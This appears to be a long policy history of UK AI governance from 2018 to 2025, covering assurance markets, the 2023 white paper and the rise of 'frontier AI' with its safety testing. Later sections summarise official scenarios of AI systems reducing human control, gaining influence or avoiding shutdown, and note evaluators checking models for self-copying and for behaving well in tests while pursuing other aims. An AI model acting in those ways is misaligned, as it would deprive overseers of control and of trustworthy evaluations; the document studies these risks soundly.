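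The ministry adopted five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Several would fit easily into Leslie's guide. Because weapons are built to cause damage, a safe military system has to be one that does what its commander lawfully intends, without hurting the wrong people or failing the troops who depend on it. The reliability, security and robustness that Leslie describes matter at least as much here as in a benefits office.

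"Responsible" also has a stricter meaning in the armed forces, where commanders give orders within a chain of command and answer for them under the law of armed conflict. Civilian papers mostly use the word to describe good conduct by companies, often under voluntary codes. The Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It was writing about human control years before civilian ministers made it a main theme, though it was concerned with a commander's control of a particular weapon.

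The ministry relied on its own codes and regulations to enforce all this. The market also played a part because much military software comes from outside suppliers. CDEI planned to work with defence organisations to develop ways of checking such systems.

### What had changed by 2025

Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the policy of encouraging assurance. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* of January 2025 included a chapter titled "Enabling safe and trusted AI development through regulation, safety and assurance", which now listed safety and assurance separately. By then the government had an AI Safety Institute for the most capable models, while assurance covered AI of every kind.

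In September, DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Its basic argument, already familiar in 2021, was that independent checks build confidence, which leads to adoption and growth. A written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), made the argument in almost those terms. The reasoning about how to achieve this had changed in several ways since 2021.

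In 2021 the Centre was unsure whether an assurance market would form. One had formed by 2025, but DSIT said the quality of its products was "currently unclear". It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could themselves lead to harm. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Her foreword mentions 524 companies and the introduction an estimated 161, so the count depends heavily on which firms are included.

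Officials compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with people. In 2021 CDEI had called the accreditation of specific services, such as certification schemes, "a practical first step", but DSIT now thought the market too immature for that. Technical standards were still developing, many assurance jobs were tailored to each case, and a certificate might imply agreement on good practice where none existed. Small firms might also struggle with the cost and delay.

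DSIT planned to take the chosen route gradually, saying that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assessors need and list the information they require from clients. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. BCS, the chartered institute for information technology, welcomed the plan and said it reflected long-standing recommendations from its members. BCS certifies professionals, so it had an interest in the outcome. It went on to lead the consortium's work on professionalisation, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a statement by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

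Regulation was less prominent in the government's plans for AI assurance by 2025. In 2021 it was one of six priorities, and the Centre wanted every regulator to publish requirements that assessors could check. In 2025 DSIT set out to remove four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and lack of innovation. DSIT also excluded the certification of AI products from its work. The government's new effort went into checking those who assess AI, and it did not require any AI product to pass an assessment.

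The other large change was that the government began to link assurance to future systems. The 2021 Strategy had covered general intelligence and assurance in separate parts. In 2025 DSIT wrote that AI performing at or above human level on most cognitive tasks "looks increasingly likely to emerge in the near future", and gave this as a reason to develop new ways of assuring AI. It announced an £11 million fund to develop them. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would continue to study security risks from advanced AI, and the assurance market would have to deal with the same technology once businesses and public services began to use it.

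### Assurance without binding rules

This policy can be criticised for turning safety into a commercial service. A company can decide whether to buy assurance, which questions to ask and whom to hire, and no general AI law requires it to do any of this. The people most exposed to a bad system usually have no part in the transaction. CDEI's table of roles lists "N/A" for affected individuals under "role in demonstrating trustworthiness".

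The Centre itself made many of the arguments against relying on the market. It warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission flattering assessments to help their reputations, and said that AI suppliers' economic incentives conflict with reliable assurance. As examples of past failures, it cited Volkswagen, which programmed cars to give false emissions figures in tests, and credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis gave top ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be almost worthless.

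The government said assurance would work alongside regulation. Data protection, equality and product safety law already applied to AI, and assurance would help organisations comply and help regulators check compliance. CDEI added that regulators could never inspect everything themselves. It also thought rules written too early might set standards too low or follow popular sentiment. To prevent ethics washing, it wanted clearly defined requirements across the full range of risks, with organisations held to account for meeting them.

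This is a good answer where binding requirements exist. Makers of medical devices, for example, need evidence of safety to sell their products legally, and a specialist firm can help produce it. Volkswagen's cheating also shows that legal limits fail without honest testing. For many other uses of AI, the answer depended on requirements that the government had not yet written. The white paper came a year late, its principles had no statutory force, and the code of ethics proposed in 2025 was voluntary.

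Commercial pressure might partly fill the gap. techUK reported in June 2026 that investors were asking for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers were taking it into account and that buyers were starting to write AI governance into contracts. A supplier that needs investment, insurance and customers may then have little choice but to obtain assurance. But techUK represents the industry, and investors and insurers care most about their own losses, which are very small when a rejected job applicant never learns the reason.

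Assessors also need access to the systems they judge. CDEI recognised in 2021 that companies might refuse access to protect trade secrets, and DSIT found in 2025 that assurance firms often struggled to get the information they needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even the government's own AI Security Institute depends on companies' consent, because it has no legal power to make them share their models. A private auditor who presses too hard for access can also lose the client. DSIT proposed guidelines on what clients should share, and said it would explore "in the future" how to put them into practice.

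## Safety as a principle for regulators: the 2023 white paper

Assurance gave companies a way to show that an AI system worked. Ministers left Britain's existing regulators to decide what companies should show and to whom. Ministers set out this scheme in three papers: the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the white paper of March 2023, and the February 2024 response to comments on the white paper.

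| Subject | July 2022 policy paper | March 2023 white paper | February 2024 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A separate principle, "Ensure that AI is used safely" | Part of "safety, security and robustness" | The same principle, plus proposals on the safety of the most capable models |
| Remote or extreme risks | Regulators should concentrate on real risks, not hypothetical ones | A central team should monitor them | "Autonomy risks" are one of three categories |
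| Foundation models | A start-up builds its product on one | Too early for specific regulation | A case for binding rules on a few developers |
| Legal duty on regulators | None for now | None at first, but one expected later | None for now, with the question under review |

### Six principles become five

In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed six principles. The first two were to ensure that people use AI safely and that AI is "technically secure and functions as designed". The others covered explanation, fairness, legal responsibility and the ability to challenge an outcome. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology merged the first two in March 2023, citing "significant overlap between these concepts".

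A reliable system is not always a safe one, though the concepts overlap. In 2022 the safety principle was about effects on people, and the second principle was about the system itself. After the two principles were merged, most of the practical instructions concerned the system, which should be technically secure and function reliably throughout its life. Officials still asked every regulator to assess whether AI could endanger safety in its field, though they expected safety to be "a core consideration for some regulators and more marginal for others".

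Other changes broadened the principle but weakened its wording on testing. The 2022 paper called for reliability "under conditions of normal use", and the white paper dropped that limit. It also added that organisations should identify, assess and manage risks continually, which suits software that changes after sale. In the 2022 paper, a system's functioning, resilience and security "should be tested and proven", subject to context and proportionality, whereas under the white paper regulators "may require" companies to test regularly or carry out due diligence.

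Ministers were more specific about harm than their predecessors had been in 2018. They counted physical harm to people, damage to property and harm to mental health as safety risks. In their example, an AI assistant recommends a dangerous activity it found on the internet without explaining the context, and the user gets hurt trying it. They listed bias, privacy and disinformation as separate risks, so "safe" no longer covered all of ethics. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), described the five principles together in broader terms in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, calling them a statement of what "good, responsible, trustworthy AI looks like".

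"Security" had two senses in the white paper. In the list of risks, it meant protection from people who use AI to attack others, such as unskilled hackers who use a language model to write phishing emails. In the first principle, it mostly meant protecting the AI system itself from attack. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* kept to the second sense when it cited the principle, but the first sense is closer to what officials meant by "AI security" from 2025.

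### How the scheme works

Ministers kept the 2018 view that government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the danger depends on the setting. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. For the same reason, they refused to label whole sectors high risk, pointing out that AI in critical infrastructure might only spot scratches on machinery.

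The government publishes the principles, and each regulator works out what they mean in its own field. It tells businesses what it expects, usually through guidance, and enforces the law with the powers it already has. A central team in the department keeps a register of AI risks, looks for any that no regulator covers, and checks whether the system is holding back innovation. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator because they thought it would bring "complexity and confusion" and conflict with the existing ones.

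Regulators also had to consider the risks of not using AI. Some had told the department that a risk assessment should include the failure to use AI where it would help, for instance in heavy industry or healthcare. On this view, safety can be a reason to adopt a system as well as to restrict it.

The principles had no legal force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to introduce a duty, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to "have due regard" to them. A regulator would then have to show that it had considered each principle, but it could conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they would not introduce the duty if the voluntary system proved effective.

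The UK government first gave regulators central guidance in February 2024, in *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles*. The guidance described the principles as "voluntary" and left their use to each regulator's discretion. On safety, it suggested that regulators define the term for their own field, give businesses examples of risk assessments, and encourage companies to share test results along the supply chain.

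### An AI tool that reads X-rays

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. Software intended for diagnosis is a medical device, so the main regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's job includes ensuring that devices meet standards of safety, quality and effectiveness, as its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) explains.

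To count as safe, the program would have to find cancers reliably in the kinds of patient it will be used on, without too many false alarms. It should work with images from different scanners, which is part of robustness, and resist tampering, which is part of security. The company would also have to monitor it after sale, because an update or a change in the hospital's patients could make it less accurate. According to techUK's *MHRA publishes its strategic approach to artificial intelligence* (2024), AI used as a medical device must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 across its whole life cycle. If the program proved unsafe, the MHRA could require its removal from the market, and serious breaches could lead to prosecution.

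Other regulators also have a role in this case. The Information Commissioner's Office would deal with misuse of patients' records. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could take an interest if the program missed more cancers in one ethnic group than in another. The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals in England. The MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and two other health bodies run a joint advice service so that companies don't have to approach each one separately. By February 2024 the service's guidance for developers had received more than 2,800 visits.

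The scheme looks good in this example, but nearly all its force comes from laws older than the white paper. The MHRA began its programme on software and AI in 2021. It said in 2024 that it had taken "significant steps" to adopt the white paper's recommendations, and the principles may well have helped it organise that work. A planned change in the law would probably have more effect than the principles. The law firm Burges Salmon (2024) reported that new regulations would move many AI products out of Class I, the lowest-risk group of devices, and into higher classes. Makers of most Class I devices can declare their own compliance, but devices in higher classes need outside approval.

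A doctor might also upload the same X-ray to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what it shows. Whether device law applies depends largely on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and the chatbot's developer may never have offered it for diagnosis. The patient faces much the same danger from a missed tumour, but the MHRA has far less power over the developer.

### Models with no single regulator

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit. A defect in such a model could quickly spread to every product that other firms had built on it. Researchers disagreed about how foundation models worked, what they could do and what risks they posed.

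The 2022 paper had treated language models as components that businesses use in their products. In its case study, a start-up builds a customer service platform on a language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The regulators of those fields would tell the start-up what to do, ideally in joint guidance. The case study includes no requirements for the company that trained the model.

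In March 2023 ministers called specific regulation of foundation models "premature". They said that giving the models' developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation, since other firms could use the models in so many ways. They did raise the idea of monitoring the computing power that companies use to train models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. They also mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce, whose job at that point was to build British capability.

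Extreme risks fitted the scheme even less well. In 2022 ministers wanted regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". This gave regulators little reason to think about dangers that had not yet appeared, although ministers did promise to consider how to watch for long-term risks. The white paper, by contrast, told the central team to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, giving as examples biosecurity and "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

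These dangers come from outside regulated sectors such as health, finance and transport. A person might ask a model for help in making a pathogen, or an AI system might escape human control. The best chance to prevent either is probably when a company trains the model or decides whether to release it, but the white paper put no new duty on companies at that stage. If the central team found such a risk, it could propose a change to a regulator's remit, but it could not order anyone to do anything.

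The science was unsettled in early 2023, and ministers, like CDEI before them, worried about making rules too early. But the uncertainty also made them less confident that existing rules would cope, because if nobody knew what a model could do, neither did the regulators of its many uses.

### What the February 2024 response added

Over the next eleven months, the government hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then kept the five principles and added policy aimed at the models themselves. Donelan now called the approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety" and described the white paper the same way, although its foreword had not used the term "pro-safety".

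The department sorted AI risks into three groups.

| Category | Examples in the response | Main answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | Biased recruitment, surveillance at work, false information, disputes over copyright | Existing regulators and departments |
| Misuse risks | Election interference, cyberattacks, weapons design, fraud | Criminal law, security agencies, online safety law |
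| Autonomy risks | People relying on AI for important decisions, AI agents that reduce human control | Testing by the AI Safety Institute, possible duties on developers |

The government had called the third group "loss of control" in a discussion paper the previous autumn, and the department renamed it "autonomy" without giving a reason. The new term is milder and describes a feature of the system, while the old one described what might happen to people. The department gave societal harms 22 numbered paragraphs, misuse nine and autonomy two. That partly reflects how much regulators and departments were already doing about societal harms, and officials said they were not ranking the risks.

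The new policy concerned "highly capable general-purpose AI", which the department defined as foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It had used almost the same definition for "frontier AI" at the summit. Officials wrote that developers of these systems faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" while their products presented "some of the greatest potential risk".

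They illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. The tool wrongly rejects a candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the firm liable because it used the tool, although it is the least able to find or fix the fault. The company that trained the model may face no claim.

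The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made what it called a pro-innovation case for "targeted binding requirements" on a small number of developers. These might cover openness about training data, risk management, company governance and steps against misuse or bias. The computing power used in training and scores on tests of potentially dangerous abilities would help determine which models the rules covered. Officials planned to change the thresholds as the technology advanced. They also asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and whether certain abilities should trigger controls on its open release.

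Ministers wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", but they set conditions for legislating that were each sensible and together made it easy to wait. They wanted evidence that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that companies would not all carry out voluntary measures effectively, and that regulators could not deal with the risk under current law. They also had to find a targeted measure that would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation or competition.

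### Two meanings of safety in one policy

Under the first principle, safety depended on how a system performed in a particular use. The MHRA would ask whether the X-ray program was safe for patients in a hospital. In the proposals on highly capable models, safety meant protecting the public from what a model could do in any setting, including uses its developer did not want. For example, the AI Safety Institute would ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

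A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A program that is very good at finding tumours in X-rays might be built on a general-purpose model that would also help a criminal design a poison, while a model with no dangerous abilities might be bad at finding tumours. The two tests also led to different decisions. The MHRA can keep an unsafe device off the market, whereas the Institute was not a regulator and did not aim to declare any system "safe", because the available methods could not support that conclusion.

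The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its glossary that it often used "safety" to mean "prevention of or protection against AI-related harms". This definition covers both meanings, as well as bias and copyright disputes, so readers have to work out from each passage which harm officials meant. The same entry defined "AI security" more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from technical interference such as cyberattacks.

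### Criticism of principles without powers

The department received 409 written replies to the white paper. Over half of those who answered the relevant question thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them effectively. Half thought the government had balanced innovation and risk correctly, while some critics said it had put growth ahead of safety. Donelan reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach. Their support is weak evidence that the approach protected the public, since the white paper had placed no new duties on companies that develop foundation models.

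Many of the critics worried about problems that fall between regulators. Ministers had already seen one with self-driving vehicles, because the state had controlled road safety by licensing human drivers and had no ready way to license software that drives. In reply, the department pointed to its central risk team and a planned steering committee of regulators and officials. Nearly all respondents agreed that existing regulators should lead, and the department argued that specialists in medicine or aviation know their fields better than a new AI regulator could. This argument is persuasive for the X-ray program but much weaker for a general-purpose model, which has no sector, as ministers largely accepted by 2024.

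Another complaint was that regulators lacked powers. The 2022 paper had noted that the Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations that break data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot issue fines under equality law. Some regulators told the department that they had no statutory basis for even considering the principles. Most respondents who addressed the proposed duty supported it, and around a third wanted further legal measures, such as stronger powers to investigate.

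Ministers answered that early legislation would burden businesses, especially small ones with no legal staff, and that voluntary principles would let the government learn what worked. Ministers were right that the duty needed care, but it would have solved only part of the problem, because a regulator required to consider fairness still cannot fine anyone unless Parliament has given it that power. The February 2024 response promised money to improve regulators' skills and a review of gaps in their powers.

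Many respondents also thought that AI was developing faster than the process of regulating it. Ministers used the same fact to defend their approach, saying that they could revise principles much more quickly than an Act of Parliament. In eleven months they moved from calling action on foundation models premature to making a case for binding rules, but what regulators and developers had to do changed more slowly. Nineteen months after the first paper, regulators had initial guidance that they were free to ignore and a request to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Sunak's government left office that July without introducing either the duty on regulators or the requirements on developers. Labour, which succeeded it, had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

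## How frontier AI entered official language in 2023

In the white paper of March 2023, ministers used the term "foundation models" for the general-purpose systems that no single regulator covered, and thought it was too early to regulate them. By October they were calling the most advanced of these systems "frontier AI" and asking whether people might lose control of them. They had also given officials the new job of testing companies' models for dangerous abilities.

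### From building models to testing them

Ministers launched the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million and made it responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in foundation models (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). A summary of the announcement by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) quotes the aim of "safe and reliable" models that would build "sovereign" national capabilities. Ministers hoped to transform sectors including healthcare and education.

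In April 2023, "safe" still meant roughly what it had meant in the papers on assurance. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* quotes the government calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop", because they would lead people and businesses to trust AI enough to adopt it. On this view, a safe model was one that a hospital or school could depend on, and the Taskforce would help Britain to have safe models of its own.

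Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), refers to governance for "the next technological frontier", meaning AI in general. The National (2023) quoted the statement's list of risks, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ministers had already mentioned existential risk in the white paper, as something for a central team to monitor, but now the prime minister was discussing it publicly with three of the companies whose products might cause it.

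In June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. By 18 June, when ministers named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair, they had made safety research before the summit "a key focus". The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, mixes old and new vocabulary. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, spoke of "responsible and ethical development" and "trustworthy tools", language familiar from government papers since 2018. Hogarth described AI safety as a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He meant research into the risks of increasingly capable systems rather than work to make products reliable enough to sell.

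The companies promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Hogarth agreed to measures to manage conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

### July: a definition based on danger

On 6 July, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten the public. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, quotes the full definition in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post about the term's history on the blog Making Science Public.

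Anderljung and his co-authors gave three reasons why these models were hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and stopping the abilities from spreading is difficult. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, lists some of the paper's examples, such as a model that lets non-experts design new biochemical weapons or one that runs mass disinformation campaigns with little human effort.

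Four days later Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager summarised the argument in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They added "global security" to what was under threat and listed "evading human control" among the dangerous abilities.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft defined frontier models differently on 26 July, when they set up the Frontier Model Forum to promote responsible development. Their definition covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excluded every model the four companies had already released.

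### September: two official definitions

Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes their definition of frontier AI, which matches the one in the Centre for the Governance of AI's post word for word. On 25 September, they published an introduction to the summit that defined frontier AI by what it could do and didn't mention danger. They kept this definition in the October discussion paper.

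| Text | Test | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors, 6 July | Danger | Foundation models whose abilities could pose "severe risks to public safety" | Leading models with no dangerous abilities, specialised systems |
| Centre for the Governance of AI post, 10 July | Danger | Similar, with threats to "global security" added | The same |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | Capability | Models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones | Every model already available |
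| Taskforce announcement, 7 September | Danger | The wording of the 10 July post | As for that post |
| Summit introduction, 25 September, and discussion paper, 26 October | Capability | General-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced of the day | Older models, even dangerous ones, and specialised systems |

If the best model of 2023 could help a beginner attack a computer network, it would still be frontier AI two years later under the danger definition, because it could do as much harm as before. Under the capability definition, it would have stopped counting as frontier AI as soon as better models overtook it, even though criminals could still use it.

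The danger definition is harder to apply because someone has to judge whether a model could threaten the public, and the methods for doing so were immature in 2023. The word "could" also makes the definition broad, since it may cover any powerful model that nobody has shown to be harmless. The capability definition is easier to apply because it compares a model with its leading competitors. It was probably also more convenient for a summit, since a government could accept it without conceding that its own companies' products were dangerous.

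Officials made danger a criterion again when they set the summit's scope. *AI Safety Summit*, the introduction the UK government published in September, includes specialised systems with dangerous abilities, and a diagram in the October discussion paper gives bioengineering models as an example. The diagram excludes low-risk specialised systems and all foundation models behind the frontier, so fraud committed with the previous year's chatbot would have been outside the scope.

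The summit introduction also defined "safety" more broadly than the range of risks the summit would mainly cover. Officials acknowledged that the term had no agreed definition and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic, which would include biased recruitment. A few paragraphs later, they limited the summit mainly to two risks: misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control.

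### Who first used the term

Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London and an advocate of responsible AI, wrote on Twitter in October that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, asked for the source. Stilgoe replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, though he understood that people had used the term before. Their exchange led Nerlich to look for earlier uses.

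She began by reading through results from 2006 onwards in Nexis, a news database. Many were irrelevant matches for phrases such as "the final frontier". The first real uses she found were from 2018, and quite a few were in Chinese news sources. On 12 March that year, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted a new generation of experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading "on frontier AI research such as deep learning".

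Her search of Scopus, a database of scholarly articles, found only nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest result for each term was a 2019 article by Chinese authors, one about medicine and the other about finance. The medical article discussed ethics and called for global governance to ensure "trustworthy" AI in healthcare, but it used "frontier" to mean advanced.

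These results show that OpenAI did not invent the phrase, but they are less decisive about what it meant in 2023. In the Chinese examples "frontier" is an ordinary adjective, much as in "frontier technology", which the Oxford English Dictionary records in a 1955 example about guided missiles. Nerlich found no use before July 2023 in which "frontier AI" named a class of models that might endanger the public. Stilgoe was therefore wrong about where the phrase came from but had a point about the definition, which OpenAI staff helped to write and OpenAI published on its website. Nerlich noted that the early Chinese uses needed more research, and neither database is a good guide to what people at AI companies were saying to one another.

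### What the Taskforce hired people to do

In its first progress report, published on the day of the renaming, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Hogarth, who wrote the report, argued that a neutral body had to do the testing because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". As examples of what to test for, he said that a model that writes software nearly as well as people could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that is good at modelling biology could make biological weapons easier to produce.

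When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one researcher with three years' experience of frontier AI. He reported 50 years of combined experience after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude because it counts what people did before they joined, but he started with almost nothing and could not match company salaries.

The recruits had mostly worked in machine learning or on the risks of advanced AI. Yarin Gal, head of a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, whose Cambridge group worked partly on alignment, helped plan the research. Others came from DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety. They were to run evaluations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

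The Frontier AI Taskforce worked with outside partners on specific risks. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, studied cyber risks. In its second report, on 30 October, the Taskforce added Apollo Research to work on loss of control (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Apollo looks for models that behave well in tests while pursuing other aims.

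National security was prominent from the start. Three of the first seven members of the advisory board were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Only one member, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there to speak about how public services might use frontier AI.

The Taskforce also worked on present harms. It hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on ethics and accountability in machine learning, partly to evaluate effects on society. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to do similar work. "Societal harm" was one of four subjects of the Taskforce's demonstrations at the summit, alongside misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

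Neither of Hogarth's reports mentioned anyone whose job was to build a British rival to ChatGPT. The government had not formally dropped that aim. In UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement of 19 September, ministers explained the Taskforce's new name as "acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". They also wrote that the team would "strengthen UK AI capability" and find uses for frontier models in the public sector. The Taskforce's hiring is better evidence of its priorities, and by September it had hired almost entirely for research on risk.

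### The October discussion paper

Sunak gave a speech on 26 October about a global responsibility to understand and address the risks of AI so that future generations could enjoy its benefits, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. He also announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue the Taskforce's work over the longer term. The government published its discussion paper, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, on the same day.

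Officials sorted the risks in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, subtitled "capabilities and risks", under three headings.

| Category | Dangers discussed | Evidence and doubts in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | False or misleading information, lost jobs, bias | Models already reproduced biases in their training data; effects on jobs were uncertain |
| Misuse | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deliberate disinformation | Criminals already used AI in scams; studies had not shown whether models helped weapons makers more than a web search |
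| Loss of control | People hand over too many decisions, or AI systems actively gain influence | Early signs of some relevant abilities; experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood |

Officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. An AI system might also act to reduce human control, either because someone told it to or because training gave it the wrong goals. To succeed, it would need both a tendency to act this way and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures. Officials saw early signs of that ability in manipulation and hacking, but judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk. AI agents, for example, often got stuck in loops.

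Some of the causes officials identified apply to all three categories. Developers could not explain how their own models worked, and testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards. Companies might also spend too little on safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Officials compared this to carbon emissions, where the polluter pays only part of the cost.

In the paper, officials warned of threats to global stability but called "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology" the overarching risk, because it would permanently deprive people of the benefits. In 2018, ministers had given much the same reason for caring about safety. The dangers were now weapons and uncontrollable machines, but officials still presented action against them partly as a way to secure the benefits of AI.

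The paper proposed more research and international cooperation, but no new duties on companies. It was a contribution to debate, and officials stated at the top that it did not represent a policy position.

### The wording on existential threat

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* after consulting more than 50 experts. The paper defined an existential risk as one of "human extinction or societal collapse". Its main finding was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI if people misused the systems, controlled them inadequately or gave them the wrong aims. It added that many experts considered this highly unlikely.

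This finding is about the limits of the evidence and does not estimate the probability of extinction. Two people who put that probability at one in two and one in a million could both agree that the evidence did not rule extinction out. The wording let the government take the subject seriously without choosing between such estimates.

The phrase "highly unlikely" is ambiguous. The annex ends with a scale of probability terms from British intelligence analysis, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%, which would be an alarming figure for the collapse of society. The phrase probably does not have that meaning here, since it summarises other people's opinions and the main text uses "very low likelihood" instead.

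They described three routes to disaster. In the first, a system that can improve itself pursues a harmful goal and avoids being switched off. In the second, one company gets so far ahead that its model comes to control many essential systems, which then fail together. In the third, people gradually come to depend on systems they do not understand and cannot remove. The last two count as existential risks here even though they could happen without any AI system trying to take over.

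The paper also cautioned that many of the experts predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon had "a commercial interest" in it, and that companies needed to look powerful to attract investors. The experts consulted variously estimated that AGI might first appear between 2025 and 2070, or never.

### Present harms and future dangers

Stilgoe thought the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". He wanted ministers to talk about people's actual hopes and fears. Nerlich quotes Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, who said there was no evidence of an existential threat and that looking for one distracted from inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice and job interviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to extend the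 summit beyond frontier AI.

The events of 2023 give some support to the charge of industry influence. Sunak issued a joint statement with three company heads before the Taskforce had a chair, and ministers adopted a definition from work with OpenAI co-authors. At least seven people from Google DeepMind advised on the annex, but so did Stilgoe, and most of the other named experts worked outside AI companies. The government then hired people to check the companies' claims, which suggests it was not simply obeying them. The companies' influence is clearer in what ministers left voluntary, including the Taskforce's access to models.

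It is harder to judge whether the new focus drew attention away from present harms. It probably did to some extent, because officials' time is limited. Ministers delayed their response to the white paper consultation to take account of the summit, and Wendy Hall told MPs that the Office for AI was mostly busy organising it. But the response, published in February 2024, had far more on societal harms than on the other two categories. "Mostly imaginary" was also too strong a description of an agenda that included cyberattacks, since criminals were already using AI to write convincing scam messages and steal passwords.

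The UK government defended the narrow focus as a division of labour. The summit would last two days and have around 100 participants, and other international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on bias, misinformation and automation. In the UK, the white paper's scheme covered those subjects. But no regulator covered the dangers of general-purpose models, and no company had enough reason to bear the whole cost of preventing a disaster. If a government waited for clear evidence of a coming disaster, it might be too late to act.

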